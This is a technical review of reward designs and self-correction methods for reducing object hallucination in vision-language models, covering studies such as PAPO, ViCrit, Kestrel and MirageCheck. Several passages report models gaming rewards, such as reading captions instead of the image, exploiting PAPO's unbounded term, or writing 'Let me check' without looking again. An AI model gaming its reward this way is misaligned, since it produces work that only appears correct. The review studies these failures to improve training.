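The same researchers then built training questions that a model could rarely answer without looking at the image. A typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot. It doesn't name the point, so the model must find it first. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,880 such prompts, rewarding only correct answers and the right response format.

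On new plots with more points than any in training, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. After 30 training steps, the model trained on real images had gained about 32 percentage points, while the one trained on grey canvases had gained almost none. When the researchers added a caption containing the needed information to each training prompt, the gain from real images fell to 12 percentage points, even though the images and the reward were the same. The model earned its reward by reading the caption and learned less about reading the plot.

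This is the best evidence that a reward for correct answers can improve a model's use of images without an added visual reward. Developers wouldn't have to train only on constructed questions. A mixture with one third constructed questions raised accuracy on the dense plots by 27.5 points and kept accuracy on ordinary questions at about its original level. Ordinary training data alone left accuracy on the dense plots almost unchanged. Training only on constructed questions lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 50.9% to 41.9%.

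Ye and colleagues haven't yet tested the approach on natural images, which are much more complex than coordinate plots. A program that draws a plot has an exact record of its contents, so it can make sure that the answer depends on the picture. This is harder to ensure with a photograph of a kitchen, where a model can often guess that the table has chairs and the stove has a kettle without using the image.

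Three other studies also report better use of visual information, with varying strength:

- *Video:* *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026) trained a small video model with GRPO, using rewards for only the answer and its format. On one set of questions about simple animated scenes, the gap between accuracy with and without the video grew from 0.28 to between 0.47 and 0.50.
- *Questions that need the image:* In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), a similar reward raised Qwen3.5-4B's score on such questions from 21.5 to 39.3. The training didn't change the vision layers, so the language model must have made better use of the same visual information.
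- *Geometry:* *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) found that all the models trained with reinforcement learning became better at perceiving diagrams. But so did models fine-tuned only on text, so the improvement doesn't have to come from training images.

### Correct answers and false descriptions

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, found a more basic weakness of rewarding answers than the lucky guesses illustrated by the invented stool. They trained two models with two billion parameters each to solve Sudoku puzzles and colour the points of a graph. Each model first had to write out what the picture showed and then solve the problem. A program had drawn the pictures, so the researchers could mark the two parts separately.

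In 2,500 sampled answers for each combination of model and task, the reward correlated at 0.65 to 1.00 with correct reasoning, but only at 0.34 to 0.43 with correct reading of the picture. Reinforcement learning improved reasoning more than perception in all four combinations. The reward reflects perception poorly because a model that transcribes a Sudoku grid perfectly gets no reward if it then fails to solve the puzzle. Accurate descriptions therefore often get negative advantages, even when no other answer in the group has succeeded by luck.

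Many false statements can remain after training when the images are more realistic. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on example reasoning chains, then used GRPO with a reward for the answer and its format. The questions were about spatial relations in images, including everyday photographs. The trained model averaged 65.2% accuracy on seven benchmarks, one point higher than the original model.

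In 26.1% of cases, the reasoning chain contradicted the final answer. In one, the reasoning supported a lamp, but the final answer was a box. A judge model rated only 72.7% of the visual claims in the chains accurate. The researchers regard such failures as a side effect of training for accuracy, but post-training scores don't by themselves show a decline. The fine-tuning could also have contributed, and the judge may have made mistakes.

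*Reasoning Matters* (2026) found far more hallucination in reasoning chains than in final answers on Object HalBench. Length may explain part of the gap, because a longer text has more chances to include a false object. A test that covers only the final answer will still miss most of these errors, and users may also find them harder to notice.

### More reasoning and less attention to the image

Training on correct answers encourages reasoning chains, and long text tends to contain more hallucinations. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the versions of Qwen2.5-VL they were built from. All the reasoning models did worse on five benchmarks of visual perception and hallucination, at both three and seven billion parameters.

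On 500 perception questions, four 7B models trained only with reinforcement learning did better than two that went through supervised fine-tuning first. The four scored between 60.3% and 63.3%, with chains averaging 90 to 140 tokens. The other two scored 55.7% and 59.2%, with chains averaging 163 and 188 tokens. Chain length could explain the difference in scores, but so could the training data, which varied between models. Liu and colleagues didn't retrain any models to separate these causes, and they describe this part of their work as observational.

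They did vary the length of reasoning directly, in three ways. They set a limit on the number of tokens, or stopped the model partway and added the word "Wait" to make it continue. They also changed the model's internal state at each layer:

S′ = S + α · d

S is the original state, and d is the average state in long chains minus the average state in short ones. A positive α makes the model reason for longer, and a negative α makes it stop sooner. The researchers used α values between −0.15 and 0.15. Controlling length directly is useful because models naturally write more about hard questions, so an ordinary comparison of long and short chains would also compare hard and easy questions.

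Across five models and six benchmarks, performance usually rose and then fell as the reasoning chain grew longer. It peaked at a greater length on mathematics tests than on hallucination tests. Removing the chain's content also lowered scores on both kinds of test, which suggests that moderate reasoning is better than none. The steering results need some caution because changing the internal state in every layer may harm perception in ways unrelated to length. This is less of a concern because the researchers report a similar rise and fall with the other two methods.

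They suggest that the models rely too little on the image. The reasoning models paid less attention to visual tokens and more to the instructions than the originals did, and longer chains widened the difference. In one example, a model normally saw a grey wall correctly but answered wrongly when they made it reason for longer. Some of this shift is almost mechanical, because the attention weights at each step add up to one and every new word takes a share that could have gone to the image. Attention has also proved an unreliable guide to errors in other tests.

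### Where errors begin in a reasoning chain

Qian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring*, looked for the point at which a chain goes wrong. They sampled answers to 700 questions about everyday scenes and 1,000 from MathVista, and measured the model's uncertainty at each token:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum covers every token that could come next, and p is each token's probability. H is zero if the model is certain. With natural logarithms, H is 0.69 for two equally likely tokens and 1.10 for three. The researchers counted anything above 1.0 as high uncertainty.

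Uncertainty often rose at transition words such as "however", "therefore" and "wait", which they call cognitive pivot points. They report that over 70% of errors appeared immediately after highly uncertain transitions, and that hallucination was three times as likely around these words as in ordinary description. In the kitchen, a model might correctly describe the stove, write "however", and then mention a microwave that isn't there.

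The study doesn't show that the transition causes the error. A difficult image could make the model both uncertain and more likely to be wrong, and a model may write "however" because its reasoning has already gone wrong. Still, based on the figures, a check might be most useful at these transitions.

The models rarely made such a check themselves. After uncertain transitions, they reconsidered their reasoning in only 4 of 63 cases. When the researchers prompted them to reflect, they corrected the error in 8 of 72. Even when a model wrote a phrase such as "Let me check", its attention to the image stayed low, which suggests that it didn't look again. Qian and colleagues call this pseudo-reflection.

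*What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* reports a more positive result for reflection. Among geometry questions that a model answered correctly after fine-tuning on text, reflection was more common where the original model had been wrong than where it had been right. The two results are compatible if reflection helps with ambiguous diagrams but rarely corrects a chain of reasoning that already contains an error.

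### Results on hallucination tests

Answer-only rewards have no consistent effect on hallucination in the tests so far. Qian and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with six reasoning models of about the same size, whose developers had used various combinations of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning:

| Test (higher is better) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Range of the six reasoning models | Number that improved |
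|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench | 3.50 | 3.00–4.06 | 3 |
| POPE, random version | 82.1 | 82.4–88.0 | 6 |
| HallusionBench | 60.3 | 56.1–63.9 | 3 |
| MMVP | 47.3 | 40.0–46.7 | 0 |

The decline on MMVP, which tests whether models notice differences between similar-looking images, is consistent with Liu and colleagues' findings. The MMHal-Bench results are only partly consistent with them, and the choice of models seems to matter. Liu and colleagues' benchmark results include all three models that scored below Qwen2.5-VL on MMHal-Bench, but none of the three that scored above it.

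Comparisons that start from the same model and change only the training are more informative. When Qian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a reward for the answer alone, its MMHal-Bench score rose from 3.50 to 3.81 and its accuracy on questions about real-world scenes rose from 68.8% to 69.7%. The GRPO baseline in the VIGIL study, trained with rewards on POPE questions, also improved on POPE and MMHal-Bench. These gains are modest, and MMHal-Bench is a small test, but neither comparison shows the decline that Liu and colleagues found.

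The training questions may explain some of the disagreement. Qian and colleagues' data include natural scenes as well as charts and geometry, and POPE's questions are about what is in a photograph, so looking at the image helps the model earn its reward. A geometry problem that states its measurements in the text gives the model less reason to look. This explanation fits Ye and colleagues' experiments, but nobody has tested it by training one model on both kinds of question and counting the false statements in its reasoning chains.

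All of these experiments used open models with at most seven billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. The hallucination tests in the table also consist mostly of specific questions, so they give little evidence about free descriptions.

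## Rewarding use of the image

A reward for the final answer doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from a careful reading of the image, so since 2025 researchers have tried adding a second reward that depends on the image. This second reward needs a standard for whether the model used the image properly, and a model can often meet that standard in ways the researchers didn't intend.

### Scoring a caption by whether it is sufficient

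Pan, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Ground What You See*, have the model write four things in order: a plan that picks out the relevant parts of the image, a caption describing them, its reasoning and its answer. A separate language model then receives the caption and the question, but not the image. If it answers correctly, the caption earns a positive reward. Otherwise, the caption earns nothing:

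R_caption > 0 if LLM(question, caption) = known answer, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the question is how many more chairs the kitchen table needs to seat five people. From the caption "Two chairs stand at the table", the language model can work out that the answer is three. If the caption mentions three chairs, the language model will answer two, and the caption gets no reward. An accurate caption can therefore get a reward even if the vision-language model then subtracts wrongly, which isn't possible when the reward depends only on the vision-language model's answer.

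Pan and colleagues say this reward measures how well the caption matches the image, but it only checks whether a language model can get the known answer from the caption. A caption with a false detail can therefore still earn the reward, such as "Two chairs stand at the table beside a microwave" when the kitchen has no microwave. The vision-language model could also put the answer in the caption ("The table needs three more chairs"), so that the language model only has to copy it.

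### Choosing questions and limiting conflicts

Pan and colleagues made two other changes to GRPO, neither of which directly rewards use of the image. In one, the model first writes 64 answers to each question, and the researchers keep only the half of the questions whose rewards vary most. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the model is right with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). The variance is 0.25 for a question the model gets right half the time, 0.09 for one it gets right 90% of the time, and zero for one it always gets right. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of answers with equal rewards, so this filter removes the questions it would learn least from.

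The other change deals with conflicts between training samples, since an update that improves the answer to one question can spoil the answer to another. To estimate how strongly two samples affect each other, the researchers calculate the direction in which each would move the weights of the model's last layer. They then take the cosine similarity of the two directions and add this loss:

L = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [Σ_{j in P(i)} exp(sim(fᵢ, fⱼ)) / Σ_{k ≠ i} exp(sim(fᵢ, fₖ))]

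B is the number of samples in the batch, fᵢ is the direction for sample i, and P(i) contains the samples whose similarity to i is below a threshold. Minimising the loss raises low similarities and lowers high ones. For a sample with two partners, the loss falls from 1.04 to 0.69 when their similarities move from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.5 each. The loss does not depend on whether two questions are about related things, so its connection to hallucination is indirect.

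The ablations remove one component at a time from the full method. VideoHallucer tests hallucination about videos, and MMVU tests expert-level understanding of them.

| Training (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | POPE | VideoHallucer | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 46.5 | 57.6 |
| GRPO | 83.6 | 42.3 | 62.1 |
| Full method without captions | 85.2 | 47.6 | 62.6 |
| Full method with captions but no caption reward | 86.6 | 48.6 | 63.3 |
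| Full method without the conflict loss | 86.8 | 48.3 | 63.8 |
| Full method with all questions | 87.5 | 49.4 | 64.3 |
| Full method | 88.7 | 50.8 | 65.6 |

Ordinary GRPO made the model better at MMVU but worse on both hallucination tests. The full method beat GRPO by 5.1 points on POPE and 8.5 on VideoHallucer, but the caption reward accounts for only about two points on each. The conflict loss contributed about as much, and the choice of questions somewhat less. These contributions are close enough that another training run might change their order. None of the three tests scores the captions, so the results don't show whether the captions became more accurate.

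### Rewarding a fall in uncertainty

Hou, Li and colleagues, in *VES-RFT*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, run the model on each question with and without the image. They measure its uncertainty as entropy and call the difference visual evidence sensitivity (VES):

VES = H(without image) − H(with image), where H = −Σ p ln p

Suppose the question is whether the kitchen has a kettle. Without the image, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, so the entropy is 0.67 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). With the image, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05 and the entropy is 0.20 nats, so the sensitivity is the difference, 0.47 nats.

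Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is more likely. If the question were about the missing microwave, the same move towards "yes" would score 0.47, even though the image had made the model more confident in a false answer. To prevent this, Hou and colleagues add a correctness reward, for which a program checks the objects in the model's output against the image. *Supplementary Materials for "VES-RFT"* (2026) describes the aim as rewarding the model when the image makes its prediction both more confident and more accurate. Both conditions need to hold, because if the two rewards were simply added, a confident wrong answer would lose the correctness reward but could keep the sensitivity reward.

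Entropy also misses some cases where the image matters most. For a photo of a red banana, a model might assign 95% probability to "yellow" without the image and 95% to "red" with it. The image changes the answer, but the entropy is 0.20 both times, so the sensitivity is zero. When the language prior is strong and wrong, only the correctness reward encourages the model to use the image.

Using both rewards on LLaVA-7B, VES-RFT lowered the share of COCO captions with a false object by 12.8 points and the share of object mentions that were false by 1.8 points. It also raised POPE accuracy by 4.92%.

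The first two figures suggest that the captions may also have become less detailed. If each caption mentioned six objects and errors were independent, reducing the share of false mentions from 10% to 8.2% would lower the share of captions with an error by only about seven points. Mentioning fewer objects could explain the larger reported drop, and a reward that checks every object mentioned would encourage this. But errors cluster in practice, so we would need coverage figures to confirm this explanation.

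### Comparing the image with a masked copy

Perception-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO) looks at how much the probability of an answer depends on the image. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, black out a random 60% of the image's patches and calculate a ratio for each sampled answer:

q = π(y | I, x) / π(y | I_mask, x)

Here I_mask is the masked image. They then add a term to the GRPO objective:

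J = J_GRPO + γ(q − ln q − 1) − entropy penalties

The added term is zero if masking doesn't change the probability of the answer. If the answer is twice as likely with the full image, the term is 0.31γ. The answer "red" for the red banana would score highly, because the model is far more likely to write it when it can see the fruit. But the term is also positive (0.19γ) if the answer is half as likely with the full image, and it applies to wrong answers as well as right ones. Only the ordinary reward for a correct answer teaches the model to use the image accurately.

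The term has no upper limit, and models learned to exploit it. With γ at 0.02 and no entropy penalties, training the seven-billion-parameter model collapsed, and its reasoning filled with unrelated words and numbers. With γ at 0.04, the three-billion-parameter model's average score was 34.4, against 47.9 for GRPO. Training collapsed sooner when the whole image was blacked out. Entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty, rose during a collapse with both the full and the masked image, so the researchers penalise it in both cases. The penalties prevented collapse at moderate values of γ but not at 0.04.

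With these penalties, PAPO training gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B an average score of 61.7, compared with 58.8 for GRPO training on the same questions. About 60% of the gain came from one test, counting objects in computer-generated scenes, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The other scores rose by 1.3 points on average. Counting depends heavily on the image, so this is decent evidence of better perception, though mainly for counting.

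PAPO's advantage also shrinks against stronger baselines. The largest overall gain in the paper's abstract, 17.5%, is a relative improvement over a collapsed run of DAPO, a variant of GRPO. When the researchers gave DAPO an entropy penalty too, PAPO's lead was 0.9 points. Removing the drift penalty from GRPO raised the 7B model's average to 61.3, and then adding PAPO's image term raised it only to 61.5. The 3B model still gained three points from the image term in the same comparison.

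Wang, Guo and colleagues also examined 200 wrong answers from a 3B model trained with GRPO and attributed 67% of them to misreading the image. They followed up 60 of these errors. The PAPO model answered 41% of those questions correctly and made a different kind of error on 25%. The GRPO model might also have corrected some of its errors on a second attempt, because its answers vary from sample to sample and the researchers had selected questions it got wrong.

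The extra computation that deterred VIGIL's developers from a similar GRPO comparison seems manageable. PAPO lengthened each training step by 19% for the 3B model and 42% for the 7B model.

### Finding a planted error

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ViCrit*, reward a model for finding a mistake in someone else's description. They took human-written captions averaging 196 words and had GPT-4 change one phrase in each. In a caption of the kitchen, "a red kettle" might become "a blue kettle". The model receives the image and the altered caption and has to quote the false phrase:

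R = 0.9 · (1 if the phrase is right) + 0.1 · (1 if the format is right)

The record of each edit gives the correct answer, so a program can check the model's answer by matching text. This made it practical to build 875,000 examples. The edits also change colours, counts, positions and written text, which rewards based on object lists do not cover.

The program doesn't penalise the model for copying extra words around the false phrase so, as described, it would give full marks to a model that copied the entire caption. The trained 7B model evidently didn't do that, because it found 35.6% of the errors on a separate benchmark of 607 images that requires an exact match.

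A more likely shortcut is to find the edit from the text alone, since the new phrase may clash with the rest of the caption or differ from the annotator's style. Training without the images would show how well this shortcut works. The human captions also contain mistakes, which the researchers corrected for the benchmark. If any of these mistakes remain in the training data, a model that points out one of them instead of the planted one loses most of the reward.

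The training reduced hallucination at both model sizes:

| Model | Captions with a false object | False object mentions | MMHal-Bench score | Average of eight general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.0% → 25.2% | 5.1% → 4.5% | 3.74 → 3.77 | 50.6 → 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 26.4% → 21.0% | 4.8% → 3.9% | 3.82 → 3.91 | 59.8 → 63.2 |

The caption test uses 500 images, so the smaller model's improvement amounts to 14 captions and the larger model's to 27. The changes on MMHal-Bench are too small to mean much. Many of the general tests involve mathematics or charts, and the comparison is with the untrained models. GRPO can raise mathematics scores even with blank images, so some of the gain could come from reinforcement learning in general.

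It isn't clear that the models hallucinated less because they had become better at spotting errors. The 72B model's captions improved more than the 7B model's, yet its score on the planted-error benchmark rose only from 42.4% to 43.0%, while the 7B model's rose from 21.9% to 35.6%.

Both models also got worse at finding some kinds of error. The 72B model's accuracy fell from 28.4% to 17.3% on errors of position and from 54.4% to 25.3% on errors in written text, but rose from 26.3% to 40.0% on errors of count. Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute the declines to an imbalance in the training data. Every planted error earns the same reward, so a model can score well by finding mainly the common kinds.

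### Scoring objects, relations and the answer

Park, Jeong and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Rewards for Visual CoT* (chain of thought), have the model list objects with their coordinates, then the relations between them, then the answer. The reward combines four scores:

R = λ₁ · objects + λ₂ · relevance + λ₃ · relations + λ₄ · answer

The scores measure whether the listed objects are in the image, whether they are relevant to the question, whether the relations match the objects' positions, and whether the answer is correct. The λs are weights. An output that a program can't divide into the three parts receives −0.2. A frozen reward model with seven billion parameters assigns the scores, so training can reproduce the reward model's mistakes.

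The formula adds the scores together before GRPO compares the outputs, and every token in an output then gets the same advantage. The penalties are therefore not placed at the stage where each hallucination occurs, although the researchers say they are. If the weights are equal, an output with a false object and correct relations can get the same reward as one with correct objects and a false relation. The reward is more informative than one for the answer alone, but it doesn't identify which part was wrong. A model could also protect its object score by listing only the most obvious objects.

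The parts aren't always consistent. In one of the paper's examples, the model correctly counts three elephants in a field, but its relations include a tree behind an elephant while its list of objects has no tree.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning on about 43,000 examples in the new format and continued with GRPO. The model's average F1 on POPE rose from 82.8 to 84.3 after fine-tuning and to 88.0 after GRPO. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, accuracy fell from 83.7% to 81.4% and then rose to 84.9%. Park and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to badly formatted answers, so part of the later gain probably comes from better formatting.

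Training improved the POPE score largely by making a very cautious model more willing to say "yes", not by reducing hallucination. Because half the correct answers in POPE are "yes", the rate of wrong "yes" answers can be calculated from accuracy and F1. On the adversarial version, the reported scores imply that training raised the share of present objects the model recognised from about 73% to 82%, but also raised the share of absent objects to which it wrongly said "yes" from about 5% to 9%. The increase in wrong "yes" answers came in the GRPO stage.

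### Updating the model for a single image

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Image Captioning Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, apply reinforcement learning while the model is in use. For each new image, the model writes five candidate captions and receives a reward for each:

R = S + β · P

S is the similarity between the caption and the image, as measured by CLIP, the image-text matching network. P is a small CLIP-based classifier's estimate of whether the caption is free of hallucination. The researchers trained the classifier on accurate captions and captions with errors that a language model had inserted. Both scores are relative to the average of the five candidates.

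An update then makes the better captions more likely. It changes only the scaling weights in the language model's normalisation layers, about 0.004% of all its weights. After five rounds, the model writes its final caption, and the weights return to their original values before the next image.

On AMBER, this reduced the share of descriptions with a false object from 36.4% to 30.8% for LLaVA-7B and from 38.2% to 31.6% for InstructBLIP. Coverage fell slightly for LLaVA, from 51.0% to 49.9%, and rose for InstructBLIP, from 52.2% to 54.1%. CLIP similarity seems to account for most of the reduction in hallucination, because the rates without the classifier were 31.6% for LLaVA and 33.2% for InstructBLIP. Relying on CLIP is a weakness, as it is in CSR, because CLIP also misses some errors.

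The abstract also claims a 68.3% improvement over the best earlier methods. That figure comes from a comparison with Visual Contrastive Decoding, which adjusts word probabilities by contrasting the image with a noisy copy. In Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' test, 80.5% of LLaVA's object mentions were false with this method and 7.8% without it, so the method was probably not working properly in their setup.

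A more useful baseline would use the same reward to pick the best candidate caption, without updating the weights. The full procedure generates 25 candidates per image before the final caption, and the paper doesn't show that the updates achieve more than picking the best of those candidates would.

### Gains over the same GRPO baseline

Only *Ground What You See* and PAPO have published comparisons with GRPO that separate the effect of their new components from that of ordinary reinforcement learning. The table also includes two of the other methods, each compared with the closest available baseline. All results are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

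| Method | Baseline | Hallucination test | Reasoning or general test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ground What You See* | GRPO | POPE: 83.6 → 88.7 | MathVista: 69.3 → 69.4 |
| PAPO | GRPO | None | MathVista: 65.5 → 69.5 |
| ViCrit | Untrained model | Captions with a false object: 28.0% → 25.2% | MathVista: 67.8 → 70.7 |
| Separate scores for objects, relations and answer | Fine-tuned model | POPE F1: 84.3 → 88.0 | VQAv2: 81.4 → 84.9 |

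Pan and colleagues' method improved hallucination scores over GRPO and matched it on mathematical reasoning. PAPO improved on GRPO in reasoning and counting, but its main benchmarks don't test hallucination. Better use of the image should help with both hallucination and reasoning, so running each method on the other's tests would be informative.

The MathVista scores also depend heavily on the setup. The GRPO baselines differ by 3.8 points between the two papers, almost as much as PAPO's whole gain, and the untrained model in the ViCrit paper scored higher than PAPO's GRPO baseline. Each method's developers produced its results in the table, so none of the rows is an independent replication.

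A stronger baseline would be GRPO on questions that a model can't answer without the image, like those Ye and colleagues used to improve plot reading. If a visual reward adds little to this baseline, choosing better questions may be the simpler solution. For photographs, where such questions are harder to construct, the reward could still be worth adding.

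## Checking and revising an answer after it is written

Revision edits a finished answer without changing the model's weights. Bai and colleagues call this post-hoc correction. Best-of-n selection doesn't change the weights either, but it can only choose among whole answers, whereas revision can remove a hallucinated microwave from a description and keep the rest.

### Six steps and what can go wrong

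Suppose a model describes the kitchen photograph as "A red kettle sits on the stove beside a microwave, and a woman stands nearby." A full revision has six steps, though many systems merge or skip some of them:

1. The model writes the draft. This one leaves out the cat, and the later steps usually check only what the draft mentions, so the cat stays missing.
2. A language model splits the draft into claims, such as "The kettle is red" and "There is a microwave beside the kettle". If it skips a claim, nothing checks that claim.
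3. The system gathers evidence. It might run an object detector, enlarge part of the image or just show the model the whole image again. A detector can overlook a small kettle or mistake a bread bin for a microwave.
4. A judge compares each claim with the evidence. It can accept a false claim or reject a true one.
5. A language model rewrites the draft. It may delete the whole sentence to get rid of the microwave, or turn the microwave into an equally imaginary toaster.
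6. The system stops or starts again with the new draft. Stopping early leaves errors in place, but every extra round is another chance to remove something true.

Removing or changing a true statement is known as over-correction. RLAIF-V uses similar claim checks to build training pairs, not to edit answers.

### Two early designs

*Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) uses outside tools to check and correct a draft. GPT-3.5 picks out the main objects in the draft and writes questions about them. An object detector checks whether each object is present and counts how many there are, and BLIP-2, a question-answering model, answers the questions about colours, actions and positions. The answers become statements such as "There is no microwave", and GPT-3.5 rewrites the draft to match them.

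On the adversarial version of POPE, Woodpecker raised LLaVA's accuracy from 73.3% to 80.7%. The test had only 300 questions, and the reported precision and recall imply that wrong "yes" answers, which claim an object is present when it isn't, fell from 57 to 24 (a 58% drop). Correct "yes" answers also fell, from 127 to 116 (9%).

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, trained a separate model, LURE, to rewrite image descriptions. They started with 5,000 accurate descriptions and had GPT-3.5 add objects that often appear in such scenes. They also substituted a placeholder for objects that the original model was unsure about or mentioned late. LURE learned to recover the accurate description from the image and the altered text. In use, a program inserts the same placeholders into a new draft, and LURE fills or deletes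 them.

LURE reduced the share of LLaVA's captions that contained a false object from 54.0% to 27.1%. The main results don't include coverage, so some of this improvement may come from deleting mentions of objects that were really there.

### What a second round adds

To see how over-correction builds up, suppose a set of descriptions contains 100 claims, 20 of them false, and a checker removes 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones.

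| | False claims left | True claims left | Share that is false | True claims lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 20 | 80 | 20% | – |
| One round | 4 | 72 | 5.3% | 10% |
| Two rounds with independent errors | 0.8 | 64.8 | 1.2% | 19% |
| Two rounds with the same errors | 4 | 72 | 5.3% | 10% |

The first round removes two false claims for every true one. The second round, even with independent errors, removes 3.2 false claims and 7.2 true ones, or more than two true claims for every false one. That trade-off might be acceptable in a medical report but not in a description for someone who can't see the picture.

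If the checker repeats its mistakes, the second round removes nothing more. The first round already deleted every claim the checker flags, and the second misses the same four false claims. The errors in the two rounds can be independent only if something changes between them, such as the evidence, the question or the checker.

Asking a model to double-check its answer changes very little. The model uses the same weights and the same image, with its first answer added to the input. If it misread the colour of a kettle the first time, it will probably misread it again.

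### Evidence on double-checking

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models check their own answers, using six small open models and five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered a question and then, in a fresh conversation, judged whether that answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

The paper's results table gives a slightly higher figure, 73%, and implies that the models accepted about 84% of their right answers. A checker with these rates would remove 27% of the false claims in the worked example and 16% of the true ones, so the false share would fall only from 20% to 17.8%.

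The researchers also had each model judge wrong answers from all six models, without telling it which model had written each one. Some judges are more lenient than others, and some errors are easier to accept, so the researchers adjusted for both. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own.

Models seem to repeat their errors mostly because they misread the image in the same way twice, not because their first answer influences the second. When they answered the question again without seeing their wrong answer, they made the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of cases.

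Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% over five rounds of checking and revising. Accuracy can fall because a revision may replace a right answer with a wrong one. The models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

Double-checking should work better on everyday photographs than on medical images. In a separate comparison of five models, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general benchmarks than on medical images.

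Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Rethink*, did find a benefit when they had three small models verify their own answers and try again if the verdict was "no". Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose by 2.4 to 3.1 points. On one of these, SLAKE, a medical dataset that Jin and colleagues also used, accuracy rose by 1.6 to 4.4 points. Double-checking can help, but not dependably, and the studies used different models and prompts.

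The wording of the checking prompt affects accuracy. On a general question-answering test, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 43.4% without checking and between 47.2% and 52.4% with checking, depending on which of five prompts it was given. No prompt was best on all three tests in this comparison. Asking more than one check question did not help. When the model wrote its own check questions about images of tables, its accuracy was 52.8% without a check, 53.7% with one question, 52.1% with two and 51.4% with three.

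The scores for the five prompts may be unreliable, because the same figures appear in a later table that seems to describe models with additional training. Zhu and colleagues also tried outside judges of different sizes, and the larger ones generally improved the answers more.

Older results are less encouraging. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Correct Semantic Grounding Errors By Themselves?* (2024) describes a test in which three models reviewed and refined their answers. The researchers counted a changed answer as a detected error. This signal was right 47.0% of the time for LLaVA-1.5, 47.1% for ViP-LLaVA and 59.5% for CogVLM, so for two of the three models it was no better than chance. *Self-Correction is More than Refinement* (2024) attributes such failures partly to prompt sensitivity and partly to the lack of outside feedback about which answer is right.

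Models rarely detect errors in their own reasoning without a prompt. *Sherlock* (2025) altered one step in a chain of reasoning and let the model continue. Accuracy dropped to about 25%, the level of random guessing. Words such as "wait" or "however" followed the altered step in fewer than 10% of cases, even with VL-Rethinker, a model trained with reinforcement learning. When they did appear, they didn't reliably lead to the right answer, which fits the pseudo-reflection that Qian and colleagues observed.

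### Asking a narrower question

Jin and colleagues tried to make the check more informative without using another model. Their method, MirageCheck, re-examines only the answers that the first check accepted. Suppose the first check accepted the answer that a kettle is blue. The model answers the question again without access to its first answer, and this time it answers "red". It then turns the disagreement into a neutral question about the kettle's colour. A fresh copy of the model receives only the image and this question, and describes what the image shows. The model compares both answers with this description and keeps "blue" only if the description supports it.

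MirageCheck reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 73% to 40%. Judging by the paper's figures, the share of right answers accepted also fell, from about 84% to 62%. In the worked example, the share of claims that are false would drop to 13.7%, but 38% of the true claims would be lost. This is severe over-correction, although the method distinguishes right from wrong answers better than the simple check does.

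Using MirageCheck in the five-round loop kept average accuracy at 41.3%, almost the same as at the start. It prevented repeated checking from lowering accuracy but did not meaningfully improve it.

### Kestrel and evidence from a separate tool

*Kestrel* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) combines repeated revision with a newer visual tool, the segmentation model SAM3. For a question such as "Is there a microwave in the image?", the vision-language model gives a first answer and writes a claim that would settle the question. SAM3 then searches the image for the named object and outlines every match.

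Kestrel turns the outlines into boxes, enlarged crops and short written statements. The number of outlines gives the count, and the positions of the boxes show which object is to the left of another. For colour, Kestrel relies on the vision-language model's description of the crop, so the model's mistakes are more likely to affect this evidence.

A vision-language model then judges the claim using only this evidence, and must cite the items it relied on. It labels the claim supported, contradicted or insufficiently supported, and gives a confidence score. To limit over-correction, Kestrel changes the answer only if the verdict cites evidence for the claim and the confidence is high enough. The threshold is between 0.82 and 0.90, depending on the type of claim. Otherwise Kestrel keeps the answer and gathers more evidence in the next round. This safeguard depends on how well the judge's confidence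 predicts whether its verdict is correct.

Kestrel runs for at most three rounds. According to the paper, it stops early when the answer is stable and two verdicts in a row support it. But 4,022 of the 9,000 questions in the timing test needed only one round, so the rule used in practice must have been looser.

Kestrel raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL, an 8-billion-parameter model, on POPE by an average of 3.31 percentage points across three image sources and all three ways of choosing absent objects. The gains ranged from about 1 to 6.7 points. On the adversarial questions about COCO images, Kestrel scored 87.53%, about the same as OPERA (87.50%), a method that adjusts how the model chooses its words.

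On MME-Hallucination, which tests existence, count, position and colour, the score rose by 28.34 points to 760 out of 800. The test is small, and a single question can be worth five points. The colour score stayed at 193 out of 200, which left little room for improvement, but colour is also the category in which the model supplies its own evidence.

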